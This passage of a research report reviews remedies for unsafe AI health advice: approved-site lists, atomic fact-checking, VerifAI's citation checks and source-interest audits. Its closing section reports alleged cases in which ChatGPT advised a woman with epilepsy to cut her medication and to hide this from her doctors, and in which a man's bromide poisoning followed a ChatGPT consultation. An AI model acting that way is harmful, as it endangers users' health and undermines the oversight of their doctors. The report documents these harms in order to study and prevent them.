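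Chanda and colleagues have outlined the experiment that would settle the question. It would pair correct and incorrect recommendations with supporting sources, sources that only share their topic, contradicting sources, or no sources. Detecting a rise in acceptance of wrong advice from 50% to 60% would take just under 400 people per group if each person judged one answer, and the teams that ran the trust experiments could easily recruit that many. Measuring whether people act on the advice would be harder, because people don't always follow advice they have read, as the physicians in the NOHARM trial showed.

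## Which changes make retrieval-based advice safer?

Because people rarely open sources, most attempts to make retrieval safer change the system instead of asking more of its users. The best-tested changes are limiting where a system may search and checking its answer claim by claim. Both reduced errors in medical tests, but they do little about advice that an answer leaves out, and the best-studied checker missed about half of the wrong facts when tested on new questions.

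### Limiting the search to approved sites

A whitelist restricts a system's search to websites that someone has approved in advance. *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* (Masanneck, Epping and colleagues, 2025) tested one on three versions of Perplexity's search assistant. Sonar ran on Llama 3.3 70B, Sonar-Pro ran on the same model but could draw on more sources, and Sonar-Reasoning-Pro ran on DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers.

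In March 2025 each version answered 130 neurology questions four times with access to the whole web, then four times with access to only two sites, those of the American Academy of Neurology and its journals. Half of the questions asked for facts and half described a patient. Two doctors rated each answer correct, inaccurate or wrong without knowing which version had written it.

| System | Correct, open web | Correct, two approved sites |
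|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60.4% | 78.1% |
| Sonar-Pro | 79.8% | 87.7% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81.2% | 89.0% |

OpenEvidence, which searches only medical literature, scored 82.5%.

Wrong answers matter most for safety, because that category included potentially harmful advice. The list cut Sonar's wrong answers by about a third, from 11.7% to roughly 8%. The share of wrong answers hardly changed in the two stronger versions, so nearly all their gain came from inaccurate answers that became correct. All three versions still did worse on questions about patients than on factual ones.

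A general assistant would probably gain less, because the questions came from the Academy's guidelines and the list included the sites that publish them. Masanneck and colleagues reply that they had partly reworded the questions and that OpenEvidence did about as well with a much wider collection. They suggest repeating the test with European guidelines on the list, which would show how much of the gain comes from good sources in general. A list also narrows coverage, and a pregnant woman with migraines may need more than two neurology sites. The team proposes adding a first step that picks a suitable list for each question, but has not tested it.

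Source lists may help less as models improve. When Sonar cited at least one non-professional source, its odds of a higher rating halved, but the reasoning version's ratings did not depend significantly on its sources. Agnoli and colleagues found a similarly weak link in Google's AI Overviews, whose scores for accuracy and completeness rose slightly with one measure of their sources' credibility (a correlation of 0.10) and fell slightly with another (−0.05). These measures record features such as a named expert or a publication date rather than whether the page is accurate, so the correlations may understate how much a collection of accurate pages could help.

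### Checking an answer fact by fact

A good source doesn't stop a model from misreporting it. Atomic fact-checking looks for such errors after the model has written its answer. An atomic fact is the smallest statement that someone can check on its own. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, used five steps:

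1. A model writes an answer from retrieved guideline passages.
2. The model splits the answer into atomic facts, typically about seven.
3. The system retrieves seven passages for each fact, and the model labels the fact true or false.
4. The model rewrites the false facts and checks them again, up to three times.
5. The model rewrites the whole answer with the corrected facts.

Suppose an answer recommends two years of the drug trastuzumab for a 62-year-old woman with early HER2-positive breast cancer. The second step separates her age, the type of cancer, the choice of drug and the length of treatment. The first two match the user's question, so the system doesn't reject them because the guidelines don't mention them. One guideline passage supports the choice of drug, and another gives the usual length as one year. The system corrects only the length, and a reader can see which passage prompted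 the change.

The new search in step 3 matters because the first search looked for passages on the question as a whole. In the team's trials, searching again for each fact caught more errors and raised fewer false alarms than reusing the original passages.

The table gives the results with GPT-4o. The tumour board cases came from real meetings at which specialists discussed a patient's treatment.

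| Questions | Number | Wrong facts caught | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, used to develop the method | 50 | 78% | 20% | 8% |
| Prostate and breast cancer | 60 | 47% | 10% | 0% |
| Tumour board cases | 40 | 46% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Neurology | 65 | 52% | 7.7% | 3% |

The tumour board result is the most encouraging, because the cases were real and difficult, but it is less certain than the others. One medically trained scientist judged those 40 answers under a colleague's supervision, whereas four doctors working blind judged the answers to the 60 cancer questions, of which only six improved. The 80% hallucination detection rate in the paper's abstract is for a different model, MedGemma, on the questions used to develop the method. GPT-4o caught a quarter of the hallucinations in the tumour board answers, which contained only a handful.

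The checker also adds errors. In the tumour board answers, about 15% of the facts it marked as false were correct, and rewriting turned 17% of those into real mistakes. Splitting a statement into atomic facts can also distort it. For *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), two doctors reviewed 46 atomic facts that a model had extracted from 20 sentences, and they rated 96.4% as faithful. In one failure, the original sentence said that melatonin had reduced the toxicity of chemotherapy in "some studies", but the extracted fact left out that qualification, so a checker would have tested a broader claim.

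The whole fact-checking process uses about ten times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process) as writing the answer alone, which makes it slower and more expensive. A simpler method called self-refine, in which a model criticises and then revises its own answer, sometimes works better. Vladika and colleagues compared the two on AMEGA, a test of how well answers follow medical guidelines. GPT-4o's score rose from 25.4 to 26.5 with fact-checking and to 28.3 with self-refine. The much smaller Llama 3.2 3B gained 4.4 points with fact-checking and only 0.8 with self-refine, and three recent Gemini models did about equally well with either. GPT-4o may have gained more from self-refine because a general critique can identify missing content, while a fact-checker examines only what the answer already contains, but the study did not test this explanation.

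In a randomized trial with 356 clinicians, presenting treatment recommendations as individual claims linked to guidelines raised the share who expressed trust from 26.9% to 66.5% (Adams, Marx and colleagues, 2026). We cannot tell from this whether they rejected more of the wrong recommendations. By the break-even rule in the first section, if acceptance of wrong advice rose by the same factor of about 2.5, errors would have to fall by about 60% to keep harm constant, so a checker that finds half of the wrong facts would not be enough.

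### Comparing each claim with its source

VerifAI, an open-source search engine for biomedical questions, is designed to detect unsupported citations. Košprdić, Ljajić and colleagues (*VerifAI*, 2026) built it on 25.5 million abstracts of research papers in PubMed. The system retrieves ten abstracts, and a small language model writes an answer with a PubMed number after each claim. A second model then compares each claim with the cited abstract and labels it as supported, contradicted or without evidence. Users see supported sentences in green and contradicted ones in red, and can point at a sentence to see the closest sentence from the abstract, but they have to correct any errors themselves.

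Training the first model to cite properly removed most invented sources before any checking. Across 908 test questions, it cited three PubMed IDs that did not match a supplied abstract, down from 26.

An early version of the checker correctly labelled 89% of 122 test claims, compared with 80% or 81% for three GPT-4 models that had no special training for the task. These claims came from the same collection as the checker's training data. The final version, trained on slightly more of that collection, correctly labelled only 52% of the claims in HealthVer, a separate set about Covid-19. It labelled most of them as lacking evidence and recognised only 29% of the supported claims and 27% of the contradicted ones. On subjects its training didn't cover, the checker could therefore warn users about many sound statements.

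Košprdić and colleagues also tested the whole system on 178 questions, comparing the checker's labels with those from GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The labels matched on 81% to 84% of claims, but the GPT labels are a weak standard because both models had mislabelled about a fifth of the 122 earlier claims. The checker did worst on contradictions, finding between 22% and 44% of those identified by the GPT models. Of the claims it labelled "contradicted", the GPT models labelled more than 80% differently.

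One claim in the earlier test was that the most common side effects of semaglutide, a diabetes and weight-loss drug, are cardiovascular. The abstract listed stomach and bowel problems instead, but the checker found no evidence either way. The checker apparently recognises a contradiction only when the text explicitly denies the claim, and medical papers rarely include denials of claims that nobody has made yet.

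An answer can also be wrong even when every claim in it is marked green. VerifAI's answers matched the experts' conclusion 81% of the time when it used abstracts that experts had chosen, but 71% of the time when it used abstracts from its own search. For 42 of the 178 questions, that search found none of the experts' abstracts. Comparing a claim with the abstract it cites cannot reveal a study that the search missed. The comparison also adds a delay because each claim is checked separately.

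Such a check also can't help when an answer has no citations. In the audit by Agnoli and colleagues, 17.6% of AI Overviews on high-risk questions had no citations, compared with 6.4% on low-risk questions. The gap was smaller for short questions.

These tests covered only medicine. Košprdić and colleagues suggest adapting VerifAI to law, but checking answers only against the text they cite would probably not have caught Lexis+ AI's outdated answer about abortion.

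### Auditing a source's interests

An accurate citation can still mislead if the answer doesn't mention that its source has something to sell. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, propose an audit that asks four questions about each source:

- Does the source have a relationship with the subject of the question, such as ownership or sponsorship?
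- Does the answer adopt the source's claim?
- Does the relationship affect how a reader should interpret that claim?
- Does the answer disclose the relationship adequately?

With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the rule is

undisclosed interest = relationship × adoption × materiality × (1 − disclosure)

In the earlier invented example about double mastectomy, a private clinic sells the operation, the answer repeats the clinic's claim of good results, and the commercial interest matters to the patient. The answer doesn't disclose that interest, so the result is 1 × 1 × 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. If the answer had said that the clinic sells the operation, the result would be 0. The audit doesn't penalise commercial sources as such, because a company's own page can be a good source for a product's specifications.

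If any of the four answers is unknown, the audit leaves the case unresolved instead of counting the source as independent. Each question has three possible values, which gives 81 combinations, and this rule resolves only 16 of them. A looser rule that closed a case as soon as one answer excluded a problem would resolve 66. Missing ownership records could leave many sources for a person to review.

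Zhou and colleagues have tested only the software that applies the rule. It gave the intended result for all 81 combinations and rejected 192 deliberately faulty records. They have not tested the audit on human-labelled answers or real web pages, so its accuracy and its effect on the advice people receive are unknown. The stem cell answers described earlier, which contain many links to sellers, would be a good first test.

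### Which failures each remedy catches

No study has run these remedies on the same answers. The table is a judgement based on how each one works.

| Failure | Approved-site list | Atomic fact-checking | VerifAI's check | Source-risk audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Little effect | Catches some | Catches many | No |
| Unsupported citation | Little effect | Corrects some claims | Main target | No |
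| Misapplied source | Removes some poor matches | Catches some | No | No |
| Selective sourcing | Removes sellers' pages | Rarely | No | Undisclosed interests only |
| Omission | Perhaps a little | Rarely | No | No |

None of the four remedies would reliably add the comparison with the smaller operation that is missing from the double mastectomy answer. An approved-site list would exclude the clinic but probably keep the hospital's page, the journal article and the guideline. Both claim checkers would probably pass all four sentences, since each is accurate by itself. The audit would flag the clinic but not the study whose patients were younger and healthier to begin with.

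Passage filters, rewritten queries, sufficiency tests and better source displays fill some of these gaps. But of the remedies discussed earlier, only review by a second model reduced measured harm, most of which came from omissions. Combining this review with a good document collection would make sense, as would giving the reviewer the patient's question along with the answer so that it can check for missing information.

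### Finding harm after release

Some bad advice will get past every check, so someone has to notice the harm it causes. A 60-year-old man who had consulted ChatGPT about removing chloride from his diet replaced table salt with sodium bromide and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning. His doctors learned that he had used ChatGPT only after days of treatment, and they could not retrieve the conversation.

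*The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to argue that harm from AI health advice leaves no record outside the company's platform. A doctor's advice goes into the patient's chart, and reports of drug reactions accumulate in a public record, where people can find patterns that no single doctor would see. But someone wrongly reassured by a chatbot may never connect a late diagnosis with that conversation.

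Some cases become public through lawsuits. The parents of a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT advised her on cutting her medication and encouraged her to hide this from her doctors. She died of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, with about a fifth of the minimum therapeutic level of the drug in her body. OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said that newer models are better at recognising emergencies, according to Lü's *31岁工程师听信ChatGPT减药建议后死亡，AI风险再受拷问* (2026). CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* covers a July case accusing the company of practising medicine without a licence, and its *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* covers another from September.

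The courts have not decided whether these allegations are true, and the reports don't establish whether ChatGPT had searched for sources. But the epilepsy complaint describes particular exchanges, so it is too strong to say there is "no record" when a user's family can recover the conversations. Lawsuits are still a poor substitute for a reporting system, because they cover only cases where someone suspects the chatbot and can afford to sue.

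DeVerna and colleagues want users to have a right to access their own health conversations so they can show them to a doctor. They also want companies to disclose harmful exchanges, including those they flag internally, so that others can collect and investigate them as they do drug reactions. Because companies have little reason to report their own failures, independent researchers would also get continuing access to the systems in every language the systems serve. These measures would expose sensitive health data, so the rules would have to specify who may see what.

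Investigating retrieval-based advice would require both the conversation and the retrieved pages as they stood at the time. Without those pages, investigators could not tell whether the search found a bad source or the model misread a good one. The record format that Zhou and colleagues designed for their audit stores copies of both the source and the answer, so it could also be used for these investigations.

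The same proposals would have platforms answer health questions only from sources that professional medical societies have vetted. The neurology test suggests this would improve many answers, but it gives less reason to expect that strong models would give far fewer dangerous ones. DeVerna and colleagues also want lawmakers to extend malpractice liability to chatbots that give medical guidance.

The European Union already requires very large online platforms to give researchers access to data, but DeVerna and colleagues report that compliance has fallen well short. European regulators increasingly treat language models built for medicine as medical devices, which companies must monitor after release. According to Masanneck and colleagues, Prof. Valmed, a retrieval-based tool for health professionals, was the first of its kind to gain European certification. They doubt that policymakers will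 significantly restrict general search assistants that answer medical questions.

In May 2026 a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop showing false claims about certain publishers in its AI Overviews. The court treated the overviews as Google's own statements because they combine and rewrite their sources, and it did not accept that advising users to check the results removes Google's responsibility. The same reasoning could apply to a health answer assembled from web pages, but the ruling is preliminary and concerned the publishers' reputations rather than health.
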